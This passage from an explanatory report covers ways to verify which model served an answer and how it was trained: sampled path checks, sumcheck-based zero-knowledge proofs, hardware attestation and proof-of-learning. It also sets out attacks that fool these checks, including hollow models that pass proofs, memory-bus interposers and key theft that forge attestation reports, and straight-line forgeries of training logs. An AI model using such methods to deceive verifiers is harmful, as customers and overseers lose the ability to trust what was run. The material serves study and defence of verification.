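4. The verifier checks that a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i), where φ is the network's fixed activation function. It then picks one of the a_i at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

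The researchers first considered checking isolated activations, but different models often have similar activations in the early layers, so many checks would pass even with the wrong model. Following a path instead connects the claimed output to the customer's actual input.

They compared the cost with that of zkLLM, which produces a zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation, using Llama-2-7B on a consumer graphics card. The times are their own measurements, and zkLLM's proof size comes from its original paper:

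| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus about 0.007 per opening |
| Proof size | 183 kB | about 3.4 MB |
| Time to verify | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

The new scheme is tens of thousands of times faster for the provider because it checks only a tiny part of the computation. That may be enough to catch a provider that simply runs another model. When the researchers compared the basic and chat versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 passages, every path they tested revealed a difference. They also tried to forge activations that would match the committed weights, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing. However, the basic and chat versions differ throughout. An 8-bit copy of the right model could be harder to detect, because it could be much closer to the original and the verifier has to allow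 for some rounding.

The scheme is much weaker against a provider that changes only one activation. In a layer of N activations, a random path finds the change with a probability of at most 1/N. If N is 4,096, a 95% chance of detection requires about 12,000 independent paths. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. They argue that a low chance of detection can still deter a provider that answers millions of requests and faces a large penalty if caught. The openings also reveal some of the model's weights and activations, which a company with a closed model may not accept.

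A customer can also send the same request to two providers. This method requires at least one of them to be honest. If their answers differ, the providers compare commitments to their intermediate results and repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until they reach a single step, which the customer can check. A computation with a billion steps takes about 30 halvings. Both providers must round numbers in the same way, or two honest providers could disagree.

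## Proving a computation with cryptography

If a provider attaches a cryptographic proof to an answer, the customer can check the answer without the weights, a second provider or a computer able to run the model. This is possible because checking a result can take much less computation than producing it. Matrix multiplication is the simplest example.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to check a claimed product C = AB:

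1. Choose a column r of random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r. If the two answers differ, reject C.

Take the matrices from the earlier checksum example, where A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover reports 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

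| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

Half the choices of r expose the false entry, so the probability that 20 independent trials all miss it is (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. Any other false product also escapes each trial with a probability of at most 1/2. If an entry in column j is wrong, switching the jth entry of r between 0 and 1 changes the error in that row, so at most one of the two values can make the error zero.

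Each trial takes about 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices, while multiplying the matrices the ordinary way takes n³. Twenty trials with n = 10,000 need about 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

The checksum for faulty chips was this test with r fixed at (1, 1). A fixed r is good enough for accidental errors, but a cheating prover who knows r can choose errors that cancel. For example, reporting 42 and 51 in the second row instead of 43 and 50 leaves the row's sum at 93. The verifier therefore has to choose r at random, after the prover has reported C.

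When the weights W are fixed, the client can do most of the computation in advance. It stores rW, where r is a secret random row vector, and later checks a reported y = Wx by comparing (rW)x with ry. *Maverick* (2026) uses stored projections of this kind to let a client check the matrix-vector products it delegates to a server. To check Llama 4, which has roughly 400 GB of weights, the client stores only 3.3 GB of data, and the server runs the model as usual. But the check convinces only the person who holds the secret, and a regulator or a court would need a proof that anyone can check later.

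### Sumcheck

Most such proofs for language models rely on sumcheck, a protocol that Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1992. It checks a claim about a long sum, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. The 50 in the example is

3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50

Draw a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line a(x) = 3 + x gives 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1, and b(x) = 6 + 2x gives 6 and 8. Their product is

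g(x) = (3 + x)(6 + 2x) = 18 + 12x + 2x²

and g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. An honest prover sends g, and the verifier adds its values at 0 and 1.

A prover who claims 51 has to send a different polynomial, such as 18 + 13x + 2x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51. The verifier then picks a random number, such as x = 10, and computes a(10) × b(10) = 13 × 26 = 338. The false polynomial gives 348. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at no more than two points, so if the verifier picks from 2 billion numbers, the chance of missing the false claim is at most one in a billion.

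This saves nothing when there are only two terms, but the same step can be repeated for a billion. The prover labels each term with 30 binary digits and repeats the step once per digit. Each random number halves the number of terms left to check. After 30 short rounds, the verifier needs only the value of each input polynomial at one random point.

A proof for a whole network chains these steps together:

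1. Before serving any customers, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights. One common method stretches the weights with an error-correcting code and builds a Merkle tree over the result. The provider can then prove the value of the weights' polynomial at any point the verifier names.
2. The provider runs the model and commits to the intermediate values that the proof needs.
3. Starting at the output, sumcheck turns a claim about the last layer into two smaller claims, one about that layer's weights at a random point and one about its inputs at a random point.
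4. The provider opens the commitment to prove the claim about the weights. The inputs came from the layer before, so the process repeats until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier already has.

The provider can avoid exchanging messages with every verifier by taking the random numbers from a hash of everything it has committed to so far. Anyone can then check the finished proof. However, the provider can also retry in private with slightly different commitments until the hash gives numbers that let a false proof pass, so the chance of cheating successfully in a single attempt has to be extremely small. The interactive version of the proof used by Sable, a system described below, has an error of 2⁻¹⁰³.

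### Why softmax and rounding are expensive

Sumcheck handles whole numbers that the prover adds and multiplies modulo a prime. Language models also use functions that don't fit this form. The most important is softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions:

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

The usual solution is a lookup, in which the prover commits to a table of valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) says that the work required grows with both the number of lookups and the size of the table.

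Rounding needs lookups too. To prove that 1,234 divided by 100 rounds to 12, the prover supplies a remainder of 84:

1,234 + 50 = 100 × 12 + 84

The prover must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. Otherwise it could claim 13 with a remainder of −16, and the equation would still balance. Rounding a number takes a chip very little work, but a prover has to commit to the remainder and look it up.

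Modular arithmetic creates another way to cheat, because numbers that differ by the prime count as equal. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because small numbers are fast to process, and it must prove limits on every intermediate value so that none wraps around. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the proof involves about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion lookups.

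Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work it adds grows with the square of the context length. Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384, although the total number of tokens is the same.

### What zero knowledge adds

Each time a provider opens its commitment to the weights, the verifier learns an equation about them, and with enough equations it can work out the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 ordinary Sable proofs would be enough to recover a closed model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by mixing random masks into the values the verifier sees. Formally, a proof system is zero-knowledge if someone without the weights could simulate proofs that look just like the real ones, since the real ones then can't reveal anything about the weights.

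The masks protect the provider's secrets but not the customer's. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) notes that the provider still reads every prompt, as in any ordinary service. The provider may also leak information outside the proof. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that proofs from Anthropic's system FlashProve leave the model's architecture public, and that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights.

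### Costs from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues introduced zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a forward pass of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model over 2,048 tokens. A year later Qu, Sun and colleagues published *zkGPT*, which proved a forward pass of GPT-2, a model about a hundredth of that size, in 21.8 seconds on a CPU server, apparently with an input of only 32 tokens.

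In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) criticise zkGPT for covering only a single token and zkLLM for covering only particular components. *DeepProve* covers a whole generated reply. It proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The prover can certify the finished sequence at once, so it doesn't rebuild the growing context for every new token.

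In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues wrote that a full proof still took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, so they checked random paths instead. By November, two systems had made it practical to prove the computations of much larger models on a single GPU.

The first is FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as the work of Roy Rinberg, Alex Allain and colleagues at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and other organisations. They tested it on a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only part of the network, about 16 billion parameters here. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main figures:

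- One H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB, and a customer can verify it in about 21 seconds on a single CPU thread.
- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to do it again.

The speed applies to batches of 24 requests, each of which takes about 220 seconds. *Maverick* reports that a request proved alone takes 58.8 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic's account in Infobae.

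The second system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, for 6.4 cents. Its proof is larger, at 134.8 MiB, and doesn't hide the weights.

The last column of this table shows, in billions, the number of parameters each token uses times the tokens proved per second. The token counts include the prompt.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens and time | Weights hidden | Parameters × tokens per second |
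|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 | 2,048 in 803 s | Yes | 33 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | CPU server | About 32 in 21.8 s | Yes | 0.2 |
| *DeepProve* | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | CPU server | 174 in 60 s | Yes | 0.4 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion per token | One H100 | 24 × 1,024 in about 220 s | Yes | 1,800 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 in 92.5 s | No | 1,400 |

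On this measure, the two newest systems are about 40 to 55 times as fast as zkLLM, partly because they use newer chips. Attestable, a company that has published no code, reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, which would put it in the same range. FlashProve's result is the more impressive of the two in the table because its proof is zero-knowledge and covers a mixture of experts, which is harder to prove efficiently. When Sable proves a mixture of experts, it is 6 to 11 times slower than FlashProve per active parameter.

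The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely one after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional mode covers every token of a reply but checks them against a looser standard. If the provider cuts a reply short, it still passes as a shorter reply. Sable proves each token, where the reply stops, and any random choices, which must follow from an agreed seed.

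Overheads are even harder to compare because the baselines differ. Anthropic measured 72 to 94 times the GPU time that vLLM, a standard serving program, takes to process the same text. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times, but relative to Sable's own serving program. The 92.5-second proof takes about 200 times as long as a standard 8-bit program on the same GPU, which processed a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds.

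A prover's code can also contain mistakes even when the mathematics is correct. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify the protocol and a slow verifier. The fast verifier agreed with the slow one on every test proof, but was not itself verified in Lean. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

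### The integer model and the model that is served

FlashProve and Sable both prove the computation of a model that providers don't normally run. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, whose results vary with the order in which numbers are added. Developers of proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and specify every rounding step, which produces a new model that behaves much like the original.

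Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a test text, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower on school arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit one at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

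These small differences add up over a reply. If each token has an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply has a 0.932¹⁰⁰ chance of matching throughout, which is less than one in a thousand. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider that served the ordinary model would therefore fail a strict check almost every time.

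The provider could serve the integer model instead. Solberg wrote a program that does this, and it was slightly faster than a standard 8-bit version when serving one user at a time. With 32 users, it generated tokens at 79% of the 8-bit version's rate. Customers would also have to accept the loss of accuracy, although integer arithmetic doesn't require it. *NanoZK* uses finer lookup tables with 65,536 entries, which raised perplexity by less than 0.0001. But greater precision makes proving slower. Wang estimates that proving the smallest GPT-2 layer by layer on a GPU would take about 14 minutes. For Sable, Solberg expects that using finer numbers in the attention calculation would close about a third of the accuracy gap and add 30–68% to the proving time.

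### Random checks on the real computation

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, keeps the floating-point model and gives up on proving all of it. Song is an independent researcher, and the system is separate from Anthropic's despite the name. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, the number formats, any hidden instructions, the rule for choosing tokens, and the largest rounding error allowed in each type of operation.
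2. The model runs as usual while the server records the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation.
3. After the reply, the provider commits to this record. A hash of the commitment selects random blocks and tokens, with expensive blocks more likely to come up.
4. For each selected block, the provider proves that the recorded output is within the allowed rounding error of the correct result for the recorded inputs.

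Because every check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors from earlier layers don't accumulate. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix and expert calculations.

If a share σ of the computation is bad, k random samples find at least one bad block with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

Song sets σ to 0.5 by default and takes 105 samples from each of three pools. The probability that all 105 miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a provider that tries 2⁶⁴ times in private would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion. It is necessary to allow for this many attempts because a cheat can search for a favourable selection quickly. In SLP, an earlier system cited by Song that checks only a few blocks, finding one could take 12.5 milliseconds unless the random choice came from outside.

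The guarantee covers only fraud that reaches the threshold. Song states that at the default setting a provider may skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, in every reply. The samples should still catch many smaller frauds. If 10% of the blocks are bad, 105 samples miss them all about once in 64,000 attempts. But a provider can make far more attempts than that, so the customer can't rely on the samples to catch fraud below the threshold.

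A stricter threshold needs more samples:

| Bad share at which the guarantee starts | Samples | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song defends the default by arguing that the usual ways to save money make most of the computation bad. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block bad. Storing all the weights in a coarser format made 68% of the measured cost bad, and 100% under the system's stricter rule, which also counts errors in the steps that fed a block against that block.

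A provider can skip some computation without exceeding even a strict threshold. With long contexts, it can ignore earlier tokens that receive very little attention, which changes the output no more than rounding does in an honest computation. Song found that a provider with perfect knowledge of those tokens could save 12–15% of the computation at 4,000 tokens and 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more number per attention calculation reduces the second range to 19–37%. Another method, which Song excludes from the guarantee, would remove about 70% of the work of reading a prompt while making only about 4% of the computation incorrect. Nobody has measured how it would affect the answers.

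So far, *FlashProve-Next* has produced complete proofs only for small models. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the GPU took 450 seconds to prove a reply, and the whole process took about 103 times as long as generating the reply. This run used an external random seed and 153 samples, which allows an error probability of about one in a million. Song has not yet completed the proof that this version is zero-knowledge. To keep costs down, a provider would commit to every reply but prove only a random 1%. With an overhead of about 100 times, proving would then cost roughly as much as serving.

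### What a valid proof leaves open

Even an exact proof with no thresholds shows only that an answer is what the committed weights would produce, so the proof is still valid if those weights contain a backdoor. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a less obvious gap, which is that the proof does not establish how much computation the provider did. In this attack, a provider announces a large architecture and keeps its weights secret. It places a much smaller model inside that architecture and chooses the remaining weights so that they have no effect on the answer. The provider can then compute each answer with the small model alone and still prove, truthfully, that the large model with the committed weights gives the same answer.

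The claim is true, so the proof system has not failed. The customer wrongly assumed that a proof about a model with 70 billion parameters meant 70 billion parameters' worth of work or quality. Gong and colleagues found the same assumption in public descriptions of the technology. A glossary from Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, treats such a certificate as confirming the model's size.

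The attack is probably most profitable when a provider proves only occasional replies. Proving a run of the large architecture costs many times as much as the run itself, so a provider that had to prove every reply would save little by running a smaller model.

Gong and colleagues limit the attack to models with secret weights and a public architecture. It doesn't work against a customer who can compare the commitment with a trusted reference. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from an open model's published weights, and a hollow copy would not match. For a closed model, an outside evaluator can test the service while checking proofs against the published commitment. Customers who later check the proofs for their own answers against the same commitment know they are using the model the evaluator tested. If that model is hollow, its test scores reflect the small model inside it, so they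 are a better guide to quality than the advertised parameter count.

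## What trusted hardware can attest

Proving an answer cryptographically still takes dozens of times as much computing as producing it. Remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software it is running, takes much less. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrators.

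### From a fused key to a signed report

Cloud companies run their customers' programs in virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. The hypervisor, the program that manages them, can normally read and change everything in their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP technology removes that power. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and it detects attempts to swap, replay or move pages of that memory. A small security processor on the same chip holds the keys and handles attestation:

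1. During manufacturing, AMD burns a secret into the chip's fuses. The security processor derives a signing key from it, and AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes each page of its initial memory into a running measurement, m(i) = H(m(i−1), page i, address of page i). Changing one byte or loading the pages in a different order changes the final value.
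3. The virtual machine requests a report. The security processor signs the measurement, the chip's identity, the firmware version and 64 bytes of the virtual machine's choice.
4. The verifier checks the certificates and the signature, rejects outdated firmware, and compares the measurement with the expected value.
5. If everything matches, the verifier sends its private data, or the key that decrypts a model's weights.

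The 64 free bytes in the attestation report tie it to the current session. They can hold a random number that the verifier has just sent, which rules out an old report, or the hash of an encryption key created inside the virtual machine, which shows that the encrypted connection ends there. The verifier compares the measurement in the report with an expected value, which has to come from a reproducible build of the same software.

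The measurement covers only what the machine loads at startup, typically its firmware, the core of the operating system and their settings. A model's weights usually load from disk later. To attest the weights, the developer has to include in the measured software a program that hashes them and refuses any file with the wrong hash.

### Adding the GPU

Most of a language model's computation runs on a GPU, so the protected area has to include one. Nvidia has offered this since its H100 generation, in combination with a protected virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The GPU and the virtual machine first agree on encryption keys for the data that passes between them. Software in the virtual machine then checks the GPU's certificates against its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate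 and asks for a signed report with 64 measurement records covering firmware and settings. The software compares these records with reference values that Nvidia publishes, and the GPU accepts work only if they match.

The model itself needs no changes, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Data moves unencrypted between GPUs in the H100 generation, but the newer Blackwell chips encrypt it.

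A customer needs to see attestation reports for both the processor and the GPU. Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, an operator's account of its own system, warns that some services present a valid report for the processor while whoever controls the host can still access the GPU and the weights in its memory. Intel (2026) now offers a service that checks the virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs together.

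### What it costs

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) report tests of the H100. TDX is Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of the newer B200.

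| Study | Hardware and task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100, answering requests | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

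Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, which differ from the table's figures because they divide by the slower speed and the table divides by the normal speed. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token.

Most of the difference between standard and tuned software comes from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command, and generating a token can take almost 200 of them. In a simulated model, sending them separately made each step 2.41 times as long as without protection. Bundling them into a single command reduced that to 1.04 times. The GPU's calculations barely slow down. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, and their best figures come from patched software, so a typical operator should probably expect a larger loss. Even the worst figure in the table is far smaller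 than the overhead of a cryptographic proof.

### Which code, on which chip

A valid attestation report establishes that a genuine chip with a particular firmware version started a virtual machine from a particular set of bytes, and that the virtual machine supplied the 64 bytes attached to the report. Any other conclusion must be inferred from what the software that the virtual machine started from does. If that software accepts only weights with the published hash and signs each answer with a key named in the report, a customer has good evidence that the advertised model produced the answer.

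The attestation report doesn't show that the software is safe. Asad and colleagues point out that a backdoored program also gets an accurate measurement, and that an attacker who exploits a bug after start-up leaves the measurement unchanged. If the source code is secret, the customer learns only that the same unknown program is still running.

Attestation does not rule out silent data corruption, because a GPU with a defective multiplication circuit can pass attestation and then return wrong products. It also doesn't rule out leaks. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) note that a virtual machine protected by TDX still shares physical hardware with its host, so the host can still observe some effects of what the virtual machine does.

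### Three attacks on the memory bus

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that let someone with brief access to a server defeat these protections cheaply. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. In *TEE.fail*, which describes the third attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. They built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts.

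| Attack | Memory type | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Secrets protected by Intel's SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX, and a break of AMD's attestation on fully patched machines |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

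SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The cost figures for the first two attacks come from Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, and KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works.

TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on current servers and extends to the GPU. With the stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports on any processor. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The team also presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They could then run an unprotected language model service that still passed Nvidia's attestation.

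The attacker also needs control of the operating system, according to the news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attack takes three minutes according to that report, but about 15 according to the forum post. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians or police could get the necessary access, and that someone could tamper with memory modules before delivery.

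All three attacks exploit a processor design that always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so patterns remain visible and old ciphertext remains valid. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a fix requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, which isn't realistic this year.

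The manufacturers replied that they don't promise to stop physical attacks. Intel declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, though it recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD announced no mitigations for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another physical attack, which could run unauthorised code on AMD's security processor. AMD describes that attack as out of scope too, but lists firmware updates against it from December 2025.

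These replies are consistent with what Intel and AMD had published, but not with Nvidia's white paper. Nertney and Mandakolathur say one of Nvidia's goals is that interposers on memory buses "cannot leak data or code". But Nvidia depends on Intel or AMD to protect the processor's memory, and neither company promises to protect it against interposers.

### Forged reports without physical access

Two attacks published in 2026 need only control of the server's software, which is exactly what SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. The first concerns the fused secret. AMD derives a different signing key for each firmware version by hashing the secret repeatedly. In simplified form:

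k(255) = fused secret

k(v−1) = H(k(v))

Firmware version v receives the key k(v). It can compute the keys of older versions by hashing k(v) again, but it can't reverse the hash to get the key of a newer one. Someone who breaks into old firmware therefore can't pretend to run the latest version unless they obtain the fused secret.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained it on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the security processor through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, then exploited missing write protection on the fuses. An attacker can then forge a report for any firmware version. AMD told them that no action was necessary because the attack depends on the older flaw. That answer is weak because AMD's remedy for the older flaw relied on attestation to reveal which machines still ran vulnerable firmware,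 and the new attack forges that evidence.

The second attack, Fabricked, interferes with how an AMD processor routes memory traffic during startup. It gives a malicious host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory and can forge reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time.

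### When the owner is the suspect

The case for trusted hardware is mostly practical, because an operator can attest every answer instead of a sample, serve the ordinary floating-point model, and keep the weights secret, with a modest loss of speed.

Anyone who relies on a hardware attestation must trust the manufacturer. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with trust in one, and consider that an improvement because the assumptions are explicit. Song objects that a customer then relies on the vendor's keys and firmware, and that the method is limited to certain GPUs. Outsiders can't examine much of what they rely on. Only one component of Nvidia's system was open source when Gu and colleagues studied it, and they couldn't determine which of two processors on the GPU produces the attestation report. Nobody can calculate how likely undiscovered firmware flaws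 are to cause a false claim to be accepted, whereas that probability can be calculated for a cryptographic proof.

The more serious problem is physical access to the machine. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the company that runs the hypervisor, but it assumes that the company housing the server won't tamper with it, and in a cloud these are usually the same company. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server and worries about hackers or a dishonest administrator working remotely. It can also be reasonable for a customer who suspects an AI company of model substitution, provided the AI company rents its servers from a cloud that wouldn't help it cheat. If the AI company owns the data centre, it has unlimited physical access to the servers and can easily afford the $1,000 of equipment needed to tamper with them.

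Large-scale cheating needn't cost much more, because an attacker can use one stolen key to sign reports for any number of machines. A verifier can limit this by accepting only chips known to be in secure buildings, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such checks. But someone then has to vouch for the building, so the customer is again trusting a person or a company. Attestation is still useful against an owner who might cheat casually, because substituting a model then requires deliberately breaking the hardware's protection, and probably employees who will keep quiet, instead of just a change of settings.

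### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The servers use Apple's own chips, and each one attests the software it has started. The user's device encrypts a request so that only servers whose software measurement appears in a public log can read it. Apple can add to this log but can't change existing entries without being noticed. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address and makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

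Outsiders can check a good deal of this:

- They can download the software images, which Apple promised to publish within 90 days of logging them, and compare their measurements with the log.
- They can run the server software on a Mac with a demonstration model and look for ways in which it might leak data.
- They can read the source code of some security components. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

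If Apple wanted to run a version that secretly stored requests, it would have to log that version, and researchers could then find the change. They can't inspect the servers themselves, but Apple says it photographs the components, seals each server and checks it again on arrival, with an outside observer monitoring the process.

Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, owns the servers and writes the software on the phone that checks the reports. In principle, it could certify a key held outside any genuine server and use it to sign the measurement of a legitimate release. The public log would not reveal this. The system therefore gives strong protection against intruders and individual employees, but much less against Apple as a company.

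## Verifying how a model was trained

A cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation can show which weights produced an answer, but not how those weights got their values. The claim to check is

W = Train(W₀, D, s)

This is the claim about training defined at the outset, with the starting weights W₀ added. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) defines a proof of training as sound if someone with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of forging it. The claim also implies that the trainer used no data outside D. If a company trains on all of D and adds 250 documents of its own, it can truthfully show that it used every document in D, but the claim is still false.

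Verifying how a model was trained is harder than verifying how it produced a single answer. Producing one token takes one pass through the network. Training can take a million steps, and each needs a forward pass, a backward pass to compute the gradient, and an update to the weights. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a verifier can't start partway through unless the trainer saved the weights at that point.

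Comparing a model with a fresh training run doesn't help verify how it was trained unless both runs use the same random numbers. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained an image classifier with the same data and settings but different random numbers. The final weights of two runs were on average 71.5 apart, and each set of weights had a length of about 55.5. Two unrelated sets of that length would be about 78 apart, so the runs' weights were only slightly closer than chance.

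Short stretches of training are much easier to check. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with the weights at one moment and the exact batches that followed can repeat a few steps and get the same result, apart from rounding. Most of the methods below rely on such replays.

### Proof-of-learning and its attackers

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to help owners prove that a stolen model was theirs, and to let a company check training that it had outsourced. Their method works as follows:

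1. The trainer saves the weights every k steps. The log also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
3. For each pass through the dataset, the verifier picks the Q largest jumps between saved weights and repeats the k steps behind each one.
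4. The log passes if every repeated result is within a distance δ of the saved weights.

The tolerance δ allows for differences in rounding between hardware. The verifier checks the largest jumps because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who splices two runs together leaves a large jump where they join. Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who has only the final weights would have to run training backwards, which takes at least as much computation as training. They did not prove that every other forgery takes as much.

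Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, described a forgery that takes less computation. The thief invents the intermediate weights, then slightly alters training examples until a training step on them lands within δ of the next invented weights. Fang and colleagues could not get the first version to work. A second version needed long gaps between saved weights, which a verifier can forbid.

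Their own attack was simpler and did more damage. The forger draws a straight line from a random starting point to the stolen weights, saves points along it, and declares a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats a step, the weights hardly move, and the next point in the log is also very close, so the two results agree within δ. For example, if the line has length 1 and δ is 0.008, consecutive points in a log of 10,000 are only about 0.0001 apart, far inside the tolerance. The forger does no training, and the examples in the log can be random. The forged log passed even when the verifier replayed every step.

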